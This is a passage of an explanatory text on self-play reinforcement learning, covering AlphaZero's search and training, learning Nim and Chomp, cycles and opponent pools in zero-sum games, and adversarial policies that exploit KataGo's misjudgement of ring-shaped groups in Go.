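When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The search adds the position to the tree, with the network's probabilities as its P values. It then passes the value v back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating the move's average. The sign of v changes at each step, because a good position for one player is equally bad for the other. If the simulation has reached the end of a game, the rules determine the value instead of the network.

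The following invented numbers show the rule at work after 25 simulations from one position, with c_puct = 1.

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 19 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 5/20 = 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 × 5/5 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 × 5/3 = 0.33 | 0.13 |

The search has tried A most because the network rated it highest, but B has had better results, so the next simulation takes B. If the averages stayed the same for all 1,600 simulations, B would end with about 92% of the visits, A with 7% and C with 1%.

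The search uses these visit counts to give each move a probability π_a proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ), where τ is called the temperature. For the first 30 moves of a training game, τ is 1, so the program picks moves in proportion to their visits and its games vary. After that, τ is close to zero, and the program plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search may try moves to which the network gives very low probabilities.

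At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. The program stores every position of the game together with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move at that position went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. The first term pulls the predicted value towards the actual result. If a kind of position leads to a win 70% of the time, the average of (z − v)² is smallest at v = 0.4, which is the correct value. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. In the example, it is about 1.53 with the network's original probabilities, and would fall to 0.31 if the network gave the 7%, 92% and 1% that the search found. The last term, in which ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and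 c is a small constant, discourages large parameters.

The updated network then guides the search in new games, but in AlphaGo Zero it must first win more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general program that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero drops this test and always generates its games with the latest network. It also allows for draws, with z = 0, and uses 800 simulations per move in training.

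### Why the cycle can start from random play

The cycle works only if the search finds better moves than the network that guides it. It usually does, because it adds information the network lacks by applying the rules to follow each move to its consequences. Near the end of a game, it reaches final positions whose results are certain. Silver and colleagues therefore describe the search as a policy improvement operator, a procedure that takes one policy and returns a better one. Training copies the improvement into the network, which then guides the next search. In some positions, though, the search can make the choice worse because it relies on badly wrong values.

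Search can make a program much stronger. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone, always playing the move with the highest probability, had 3,055. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Much of the program's skill in a new position therefore comes from calculation done in that position, and only part from what the network has learned.

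A network that learns from expert games is trained to reproduce the experts' moves, including their mistakes. Unlike in self-play, the target does not improve as the network does. Silver and colleagues tested this by training a second network of the same design on human games from the Go server KGS. It predicted human professionals' moves more accurately than the self-play network and at first played better, but within 24 hours of training the self-play program was beating it.

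A network trained by imitation may still become stronger than the people it imitates by averaging out the errors of many players, and adding search during play makes it even stronger. But these are one-time gains unless the network is then trained on the stronger play, which is no longer pure imitation.

Self-play can start from random parameters, even though the values that guide the search are meaningless at first, because random games still end and the rules still score them correctly. A small game shows how correct values then spread backwards from the end of the game. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and the player who takes the last counter wins.

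A player who faces 1, 2 or 3 counters can take them all and win. A player who faces 4 has to leave 1, 2 or 3, so the opponent wins. With 5, 6 or 7 counters, the player to move can leave 4 and win. Every move from 8 leaves 5, 6 or 7, so 8 is lost too. In the same way, 9, 10 and 11 are won because the player can leave 8, and 12 is lost.

A learner can learn these values in stages from only the results of its games. The table gives the probability that the player to move wins from 4, 8 and 12 counters when both players follow the same policy. That policy plays correctly when the pile is small and otherwise picks each legal move with equal probability.

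| Both players' policy | 4 counters | 8 counters | 12 counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 33% | 46% | 50% |
| Correct from 1–3, otherwise random | 0% | 47% | 52% |
| Correct from 1–7, otherwise random | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Correct from 1–11, otherwise random | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under random play, the right move wins much more often than the alternatives near the end of the game, but only slightly more often earlier on. From 5 counters, the right move is to leave 4, which wins 67% of random games, while either alternative wins 50%. That difference would show up after about a hundred games with each move. From 13 counters, the right move is to leave 12, but it wins 50.4% of random games and the next best move wins 49.3%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 15,000 games with each move.

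Each improvement in play makes the results a more reliable guide to positions one step further from the end. Once both players finish correctly from 1, 2 or 3 counters, the player who must move from 4 always loses, so the learner soon finds that it should leave its opponent 4 whenever it can. It can do this from 5, 6 or 7, and once both players do so, the player who must move from 8 always loses too. The same process then repeats for larger numbers of counters. In a fixed collection of random games, the results from 12 counters would remain nearly even, however long the learner studied them.

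A table can hold the value of every position in the counter game. Go has far too many positions for that, so AlphaGo Zero's network has to estimate most values from similar positions. These estimates can be badly wrong for positions that self-play rarely reaches, as researchers have found in Go and in Nim, a relative of the counter game that uses several piles.

### A training distribution that moves

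AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm but had started from human games. It also used handcrafted inputs and an older method of evaluating positions, so the match does not show whether human examples do harm in the long run.

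AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm and almost the same settings, but with a separate network for each game. In 100-game matches, it won 28 and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and won 60 and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. One of Stockfish's developers objected to the conditions of the chess match, especially the fixed minute per move. In a later match of 1,000 games with more usual time limits, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

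These programs clearly went beyond human games, but this does not show that they extrapolated, because extrapolation means going beyond the data on which each network trained. A network trained only on human games would face a shift, perhaps a severe one, in the positions that two copies of AlphaGo Zero produce. AlphaGo Zero's final network, however, had trained on positions from such games. Each new player changes which positions occur, and the next network trains on the changed mixture, so by the time the program plays at a superhuman level, its training data comes from games at that level.

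AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 games of self-play. Each iteration added 25,000 games, so these came from only about twenty iterations, and the final network trained on games between players nearly as strong as itself. Its skill in new positions may be ordinary generalisation to new samples from nearly the same distribution. Some extrapolation may also occur, for example when a search reaches a kind of position for the first time, but the match results can be explained without it. A drawback of keeping only recent games is that positions that improved players avoid gradually drop out of the training data.

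The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often changed as it trained. Silver and colleagues report that after 10 hours it most often played a weak corner move, after 47 hours an invasion that is also common among professionals, and later a previously unknown variation. It also learned in a different order from humans. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run right across the board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only much later in training.

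Silver and colleagues started matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish from each of the 12 most popular human openings, and AlphaZero won convincingly. AlphaZero had discovered all 12 openings by itself and played each of them frequently during training, so they were well inside its training distribution. The matches therefore show that its skill covers a wide range of chess, but not that it can extrapolate.

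DeepMind (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is a fair description of its examples, which came from self-play, but people still supplied the rules, the scoring method, a network whose layout matches the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. The rules matter most, because both the search and the final score depend on them. Within one game, they allow unlimited practice and error-free scoring, and few tasks outside games offer either.

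### Zero-sum games and the problem of cycles

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other's loss. This helps self-play in practice because one value estimate serves both players and the learner's opponent is rewarded for finding its mistakes. The more important benefit concerns opponents the learner has never met.

In every finite two-player zero-sum game, each side has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. A pair of such strategies forms a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If self-play reached an equilibrium, a new opponent could not push the learner's average result below the value of the game, even with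 moves that never occurred in training. The guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players, or to games in which the players share some interests. Even in two-player zero-sum games, a learner that has only come close to equilibrium in the positions it usually visits may still be beatable in others.

Simple self-play does not always approach an equilibrium. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) shows that it relies on transitivity, which means that a new version that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. If the learner begins by always playing rock, training moves it to the best reply, which is always playing paper. The next step moves it to scissors, and the one after that moves it back to rock. The learner beats its previous version every time but is back where it started after three steps.

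AlphaGo Zero's test for new networks would not prevent this cycling, because paper always beats rock, and each later strategy always beats the one before it. Cycles are common in games where players move simultaneously or cannot see everything, such as poker and the video game StarCraft. Hernandez and colleagues observed them with several forms of self-play in a simple environment. Go and chess are less prone to cycles because the players take turns and see the whole board. Such games have an optimal strategy that doesn't require randomising, though imperfect players can still beat each other in a circle. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier work had led people to expect.

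One remedy is to train against past strategies as well as the current one. In fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices. Suppose both players start with rock. Each then replies with paper, which makes the average half rock and half paper. Paper is still the best reply, because it beats rock and ties with paper. Scissors becomes the best reply only once paper makes up more than two thirds of the history. The best reply keeps changing, but each new choice has less effect on the average, and in two-player zero-sum games the average approaches an equilibrium. The final strategy should therefore be the average rather than the latest reply.

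Large systems more often keep a pool of opponents. In the simplest version, the learner saves copies of itself during training and plays against randomly chosen ones. OpenAI Five, which reached a superhuman level in the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, favouring those it could still learn from. AlphaStar, which reached the highest league of human players in StarCraft II, trained in a league that included "exploiters", which were trained only to find weaknesses in particular other members. An exploiter can be a poor all-round player and still provide the kind of opponent that ordinary self-play might never produce.

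*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an account of when a pool of opponents matters. The paper arranges a game's strategies in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, so higher strategies generally beat lower ones. Width represents the number of cycles among strategies at about the same height. Where the top is wide, a learner can go round a cycle while still improving against its latest opponent. A pool that contains the different styles at that height prevents this, because a strategy that beats all of them has to be stronger in general. Where the top is narrow, there are few cycles, so a small pool should be enough.

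Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a wide class of games has this shape, and they found it in the nine games they examined. The shape helps explain why self-play works in some games that contain cycles. It is less useful for choosing a method for a new game, because the width at each level is hard to know until someone has trained a range of players for that game.

### Training against the current self alone

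Two studies from 2026 suggest that pools are less necessary than much of this work implies. The larger is *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026). In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players spread armies over a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general. They move at the same time and see only the squares next to their own territory, so the game has the two features that tend to produce cycles.

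Straka and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million parameters for seven days on four graphics processors. During training, it played only against its current self, and its only reward was the final win or loss. It does not search ahead. Over two months on the game's public ladder of rated matches, the agent finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 games. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18.

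Some features of the training may provide part of the benefit of a pool of opponents. Straka and colleagues deployed a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations, rather than the latest network. They suggest that the average retains responses to opponents that the latest network no longer faces. In direct games, the averaged network led the latest one by 65 Elo points on average from iteration 4,000 on, and by 32 points at iteration 39,000, which corresponds to winning about 55% of games. The method resembles the use of the average in fictitious play, although averaging networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their behaviour. Training also included an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions random, which discourages collapse into one predictable strategy.

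The agent also needed help to start learning from random play. Two random players on a full-sized map hardly ever capture each other's general, so almost every game would end without a winner and give the agent nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues began with generals 2 to 6 squares apart and increased the distance in five stages, each time waiting until the agent could win at least 60% of games against a random opponent. The counter game and Go do not have this problem, because random play always produces a winner.

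The result is strong evidence that an agent can reach superhuman play in a game with hidden information by training against the current version of itself. It also fits earlier findings that Straka and colleagues cite, including superhuman play at the board game Stratego by a similar single learner. Their experiments don't compare this method with training against a pool of opponents using equal computing power, so they don't show that a pool would have been useless. A ladder record also measures success only against the people who play there, not against an opponent trained to find the agent's weaknesses, so an agent could lead every ranking and still be far from an equilibrium.

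Patwa (2026) made the comparison on a small scale in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*. Big 2 is a card game in which four players each try to be the first to get rid of 13 cards, without seeing each other's hands. Patwa trained the same network against its current self, against saved earlier versions of itself, or against a fixed rule-based program called Smart, for about 320,000 games per run. The table gives each trained agent's win rate over 1,000 games against three copies of each test opponent. An average player would win 25%.

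| Opponents in training | Against random players | Against a simple greedy program | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier versions of itself | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Surprisingly, the agent that had practised only against Smart did worst against Smart. Patwa's explanation is that a fixed opponent keeps leading the game into the same few kinds of situation, whereas a learner playing its current self always faces an opponent of its own strength, so the games keep exposing mistakes it still makes. Playing earlier versions of itself adds variety, but uses part of its limited training on opponents it can already beat.

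The evidence for this ordering is uneven. In the games against Smart, training against the current self scored 2.9 percentage points differently from training against earlier versions, a gap that chance could easily explain with 1,000 test games. The 5.7-point gap between training against the current self and training only against Smart is less likely to be due to the luck of the cards, but each figure comes from a single training run, and another run might have given a different ranking. But training against the current self also beat training against earlier versions on all three tests when Patwa used a different learning algorithm. Randomness in the agent's choice of actions mattered at least as much as the choice of opponent. Without an entropy bonus, the agent trained against its current self won only 37.1% of its games against Smart, and it often gave one action a probability above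 90%.

All the test opponents were fixed programs, and the training was short. Patwa notes that playing against a pool of its earlier versions might make an agent more robust if training lasted longer. Longer training would also give a learner time to cycle through the same strategies.

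## Where does self-play leave gaps inside its own game?

A self-play program can beat every opponent it meets and still choose bad moves in positions its own games rarely reach. Such errors are hard to count in Go because nobody knows the best move in most positions. Researchers have therefore trained AlphaZero-style programs on small games with known solutions, and have trained opponents to find errors in Go programs.

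### The winning rule in Nim

Nim is played with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning rule starts by writing each heap size in binary. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, this gives:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

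The bottom row, the nim-sum, has a 1 under every column that contains an odd number of ones and a 0 under the others. Programmers call this operation XOR (exclusive or). If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, the player to move can win by making it zero.

Here the player has to change one heap's digit in the twos column and leave its other digits alone. Doing this to the 4 or the 5 would make it 6 or 7, which is illegal because heaps can only shrink. Doing it to the 3 makes it 1, so the only winning move is to take two counters from that heap. This leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which have a nim-sum of zero.

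The rule works because a move changes only one heap. If every column has an even number of 1s, any move makes at least one column odd. If some columns are odd, at least one heap has a 1 in the leftmost of them. Flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns makes every column even and the heap smaller, so the move is legal. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who leaves zero after every turn eventually takes the last counter.

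A column's parity is whether it has an odd or even number of ones. Parity is awkward for a learner because changing any single digit reverses the answer, and if one digit is hidden and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the visible digits carry no information about it. In chess or Go, by contrast, half the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead.

### Nim by self-play

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's method can learn to play Nim. They trained a program from scratch on three starting boards. The first had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the second added a heap of 11, and the third added another of 13. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, because an LSTM can in principle compute parity exactly. The input showed each heap as a row of ones for counters present and zeros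 for counters removed, so the network had to learn for itself that binary is useful.

| | Five heaps | Six heaps | Seven heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Value network right about who wins | 90% | over 60% | about 50% |
| Positions won by the player to move | 90% | 92.5% | 93.6% |

The last row follows from the nim-sum rule. A network that called every five-heap position a win for the player to move would also score 90%, so the value network's score in the row above does not show that it learned anything about the rule. With seven heaps, the same answer would do far better than the trained network, assuming the 10,000 test positions were an even sample. The network does not learn this answer from self-play because about half the positions in those games are labelled as wins and half as losses.

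The policy network gives clearer evidence. With five heaps, its preferred move was a winning move much more often than a random choice would be, but with seven heaps it was almost no better than random.

Search can fail to correct these errors because it rarely tries moves to which the policy network gives a very low probability. From the five-heap start, the network gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which takes the whole heap of 9. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the 9, which loses. The only winning move takes seven from that heap, and the search had tried it about nine times after more than 4 million simulations.

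In a six-heap position, the move the network rated highest was also a losing one, but its probability was only 47.4%. The search found the winning move, though it needed tens of thousands of simulations. From the seven-heap start, the network gave nearly equal probabilities to all moves and values near zero to the resulting positions. The search did not single out a winning move even after 4 million simulations.

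### Champions and experts

The programs became better at beating their earlier versions even while they misjudged many positions. Playing strength rose quickly with five heaps, and with seven it rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish two kinds of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position, perhaps by steering every game into familiar positions, while an expert finds the best move in any legal position.

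Their example is a board with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2. After that, every move must take a single counter, so a learner becomes a champion by memorising one move. An expert must also play correctly when some of the single counters have gone but the heap of 2 remains. The right move is then to take both counters from that heap if the number of single heaps is even and one counter if it is odd, which is the parity problem again. Once the learner knows the opening move, its games stop producing these positions.

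Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found a similar contrast in Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to that corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other line. In sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, an AlphaZero-style program made a correct move whenever it could win.

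On boards one column wider, where this copying plan is not available, the same method did much worse. When a winning move existed, the program found one 61% of the time on a 9 × 10 board and 47% on a 10 × 11 board. It began all 60 test games on each board with a mistake.

### Is parity or reinforcement learning to blame?

Self-play might have given the Nim program poor training data, or the network might have failed to learn from good data. Zhou and Riis tried to separate these explanations with two controls on the five-heap board.

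In the first, they replaced the networks with tables that had a separate entry for every position and kept the rest of the algorithm. A table can store any answer exactly but cannot generalise. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy over all positions, roughly twice the network's. Self-play must therefore have visited most positions, and the search must usually have found good moves there. So testing the network on all five-heap positions was mostly a density shift, and positions that never came up in training cannot explain its errors.

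The second control changed the game so that one player could take only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9 and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with nothing left to take loses, so the best plan is to make the supply last by always taking one counter. The policy network learned this within ten rounds, which makes a programming fault or a bad encoding of the board unlikely. But the result is weaker evidence that parity itself was the obstacle, because "always take one" is about as simple as a policy can be. A game with a difficult rule that did not involve parity would have been a better comparison.

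Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to a bottleneck in what networks can represent. But an LSTM can represent parity, so it seems more accurate to say that parity is hard to learn from self-play. The training targets are noisy because self-play labels every position with the game's final result, even positions where the eventual winner was losing until the opponent made a mistake. In earlier experiments that Zhou and Riis cite, networks learning parity did no better than guessing when a modest share of the labels were wrong.

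Kong and colleagues' results also suggest that the training targets matter. They added a term to the loss that rewarded the network for choosing a perfect solver's moves, but left the search and self-play unchanged. In Chomp, the program then took 95% of its winning opportunities on the 9 × 10 board, up from 61%, and 100% on the 10 × 11 board, up from 47%. Evidently the network could represent a much better policy than self-play alone had taught it. On positions reached by random moves, it found a winning move in all 34 cases on the smaller board and in 29 of 35 on the larger.

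The same change helped less in Connect Four, where agreement with the solver rose from 79% to 85% of moves and all 60 games contained at least one mistake. The two players own different discs in Connect Four, so the gap between strong and perfect play also occurs outside games like Nim and Chomp, in which both players always have the same moves available. The method also needs a solver, so it is useful for diagnosis but can't be applied to games without a known solution.

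### Two positions instead of one

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proposes showing the network the previous Nim position as well as the current one. The current position contains everything needed to find the best move, but the difference between the two positions can be easier for the network to use than either position alone.

Suppose a player has just left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, whose nim-sum is zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. Only that heap changed, so the new nim-sum is the exclusive-or of 5 and 2, which is 7. The player now needs to change another heap so that the exclusive-or of its old and new sizes is also 7. Reducing the 4 to 3 does this, leaving heaps of 1, 3 and 2, whose nim-sum is zero again. The player only has to compare two versions of one heap and find a matching change in another, without calculating the parity of whole columns.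 The calculation would be no longer with a hundred heaps.

The method works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero. Otherwise, matching the opponent's change restores the earlier non-zero value, so the player still has to find the first winning move by other means.

Riis also proves that networks of a restricted kind cannot find the winning move on boards of every size when given only one position. These networks have a fixed number of layers, and their weights and thresholds come from a fixed, limited range. A small number of inputs is always enough to switch on one of their units, whereas parity depends on every input. Such networks can represent the winning reply when given two positions, if the earlier one meets the condition. Riis stresses that ordinary networks fall outside this class and that the theorem concerns what a network can represent, not what training will find.

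In a test with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, Riis trained networks on a million examples with the correct replies. The network that saw two positions learned to restore the zero, while the one that saw only one had low accuracy. The improvement again came from a person who already knew the structure of the answer, and because this was supervised learning, the test does not show that self-play would discover the trick.

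Kong and colleagues tried self-play on Chomp with several recent positions as input. The program took 48% and 46% of its winning opportunities on the two rectangular boards, no better than with a single position. But a Chomp board does not split into independent heaps, so the opponent's last move reveals much less than it does in Nim.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Errors in the network matter less if the search corrects them, and in chess it usually does. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on a chess position built to imitate a small game of Nim. The network gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, and the search corrected this after examining three positions. But in a position from a real game, the program failed to find a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining over a million positions.

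Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such failures systematically in KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but not see its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little, so training began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones, then to versions with more search.

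The first adversary won by inducing KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules, then ending the game by passing too. Wang and colleagues restricted when KataGo could pass, after which this adversary lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. They then repeated the training against the modified program.

The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits (simulations) per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at this setting. In 50-game matches, more search reduced the adversary's win rate only to 82% at a million visits and 72% at 10 million. At 10 million visits, KataGo would need over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

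The adversary beat KataGo without playing Go well, and it lost to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This is a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, but it stretches from near the bottom of the scale of playing strength to the top. Czarnecki and colleagues hold that cycles become rare among the strongest strategies, but this cycle weakens any reassurance their view offers about how the strongest players fare against everyone else.

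The weakness concerns large groups of connected stones. A Go player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a group that closes into a ring, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger to the ring only one move before the capture, when it is too late.

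Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost none of these games. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and, without computer help, used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also beat the program after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the strategy against several more programs.

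### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play training games from positions in which the attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

In their first alternative, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. Their other alternative replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the board, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. They trained this network from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768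 visits.

| Defence | Games lost to earlier adversaries | Games lost to a newly trained adversary at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (May 2024 network) | None against the original | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% against the original, at 512 visits | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks that the network had trained on. New adversaries, most of which started from copies of old ones, found variations that still worked. The new attacks at 65,536 visits all used rings, with differences in the size of the ring or the stones inside it that a human defender would barely notice. One adversary used a different attack against a KataGo network from December 2023. It induced KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing, and won 91%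 of games at 512 visits. This attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

The repeated contest did make attacks harder. The last adversary, which had the 42% win rate, used about a quarter as much computing power as the network it attacked. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of that network's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their figures do not cover later versions.

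### Why does the weakness persist?

Ring-shaped groups under slow attack are legal and simple, but two good players seldom produce them. Before December 2022, KataGo's self-play probably reached them so rarely that it makes little practical difference whether the adversary caused a density shift or a support shift. A very small share of practice games worked against the original attack, which supports this explanation. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that their small models learned a missing combination from a few examples.

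Rarity is a weaker explanation for the later results. By 2024, KataGo had practised many games with rings, but a new adversary still won more than half its games with a larger ring. A human beginner who has seen the trick once or twice can avoid it in other shapes. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring dangerous. The Nim tables suggest a similar limit, since the network made many errors on the five-heap board even though self-play had covered most positions.

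KataGo's main developer suggested another explanation, that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. The transformer result is strong evidence against convolution itself being the cause. A transformer does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, yet this one lost to a ring attack, misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11, and lost a few games to an adversary trained against a different kind of network. It might still have learned a similar local method, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

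Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. When both players share a blind spot, neither exploits it, so the mistake doesn't lose games and training gets no signal to correct it. This is possible in theory because a program that trains against its current self may not reach an equilibrium. All the programs known to have the weakness were trained in much the same way, although for two closed commercial programs this is only probably true.

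However, the case against self-play rests on ruling out other explanations. Nobody in these studies trained a Go program of similar strength by a different method and found it immune. The nine-round contest also somewhat weakens the case, because it added opponents trained to find weaknesses, much like the exploiters in AlphaStar's league, and the loss rate was still 42%. The nine adversaries may have been too few, and their strategies too similar. Or deep networks may generalise poorly about rings whatever opponents they train against.

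### Worst-case and average-case play

A defender of self-play could reply that this is consistent with KataGo's strength, because a rating measures average results against ordinary opponents. An adversary trained to beat KataGo measures something close to its worst case, which can be poor even when average strength is high. Nobody can play Go perfectly, so every program must lose to some strategy. Wang and colleagues accept this point and draw the same distinction.

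The reply is right that KataGo remains far stronger than any human in normal play, and the attack does not show that its victories were luck or memorisation. But the existence of a strategy that beats it is less informative than how hard that strategy is to find and how bad KataGo's mistakes are. The search used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, and it found a strategy simple enough for a person to learn, which provokes errors that amateurs would not make. Once the strategy is known, anyone who plays the program can use it, so it is no longer a rare worst case.

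The reply does not cover Nim either. Zhou and Riis tested their networks on every five-heap position and on random samples from the larger boards, rather than searching for the positions the networks handled worst. Kong and colleagues also found many errors in positions reached by random moves. These results are averages too, but over a different distribution of positions from the one that self-play produces. A program's average strength therefore depends on how the positions are chosen, and a rating earned from the standard starting position measures its strength only in positions that its games reach.

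## Why is a new task harder than a new position?

The adversaries that beat KataGo left the rules and the goal of Go unchanged, whereas a new task changes one or both.

Self-play depends on four conditions. The first is a simulator, a program that takes any position and any move and returns the next position without error. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn observed that all the successes had come in settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". The second is a rule that scores every finished game. The third is an opponent of about the learner's own strength. Against a much stronger or weaker one, nearly every game would end the same way whatever the learner changed, so it would learn little from the results. The fourth is a goal that stays the same, because otherwise a result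 from the first week of training would no longer count as evidence in the fifth.

If somebody invents a board game, a programmer can turn its rules into a simulator and a scoring rule, and a learner can supply its own opponent. The only condition missing is the fixed goal, because a program trained on another game has practised for a different goal. This is a serious problem if the program has to play the new game at once, but hardly matters if it can train again from the beginning. For tasks outside games, such as treating a patient, the simulator and the scoring rule are usually missing too, and often there is no opponent.

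### The algorithm and the trained network

The name AlphaZero refers both to an algorithm and to the networks it produced. Quanta Magazine's description of AlphaZero as a "generalist board-game champ" is true only of the algorithm, because each game had its own network. The chess network outputs probabilities for chess moves, so it cannot even represent a move in Go.

A new task differs from a new position even when the inputs and moves stay the same, as a change to the earlier counter game shows. Suppose players still take one, two or three counters, but whoever takes the last one now loses. A player facing 1 counter must take it and lose. A player facing 2, 3 or 4 can leave 1 and win. Every move from 5 leaves the opponent 2, 3 or 4, so 5 is a losing position, and so are 9 and 13 by the same reasoning.

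| Counters left | Winning move if the last counter wins | Winning move if the last counter loses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Take 1 | None |
| 6 | Take 2 | Take 1 |
| 7 | Take 3 | Take 2 |
| 8 | None | Take 3 |

The pattern repeats every four counters. A learner that mastered the original game and then played the reversed one without retraining would make a losing move from 6, 7, 10 and 11. From 8 or 12, its training would not favour any move. All these positions occurred in training, so this is a concept shift without covariate shift. More practice at the original game would not help, but the same algorithm would learn the reversed game about as easily as the original if it were trained from scratch.

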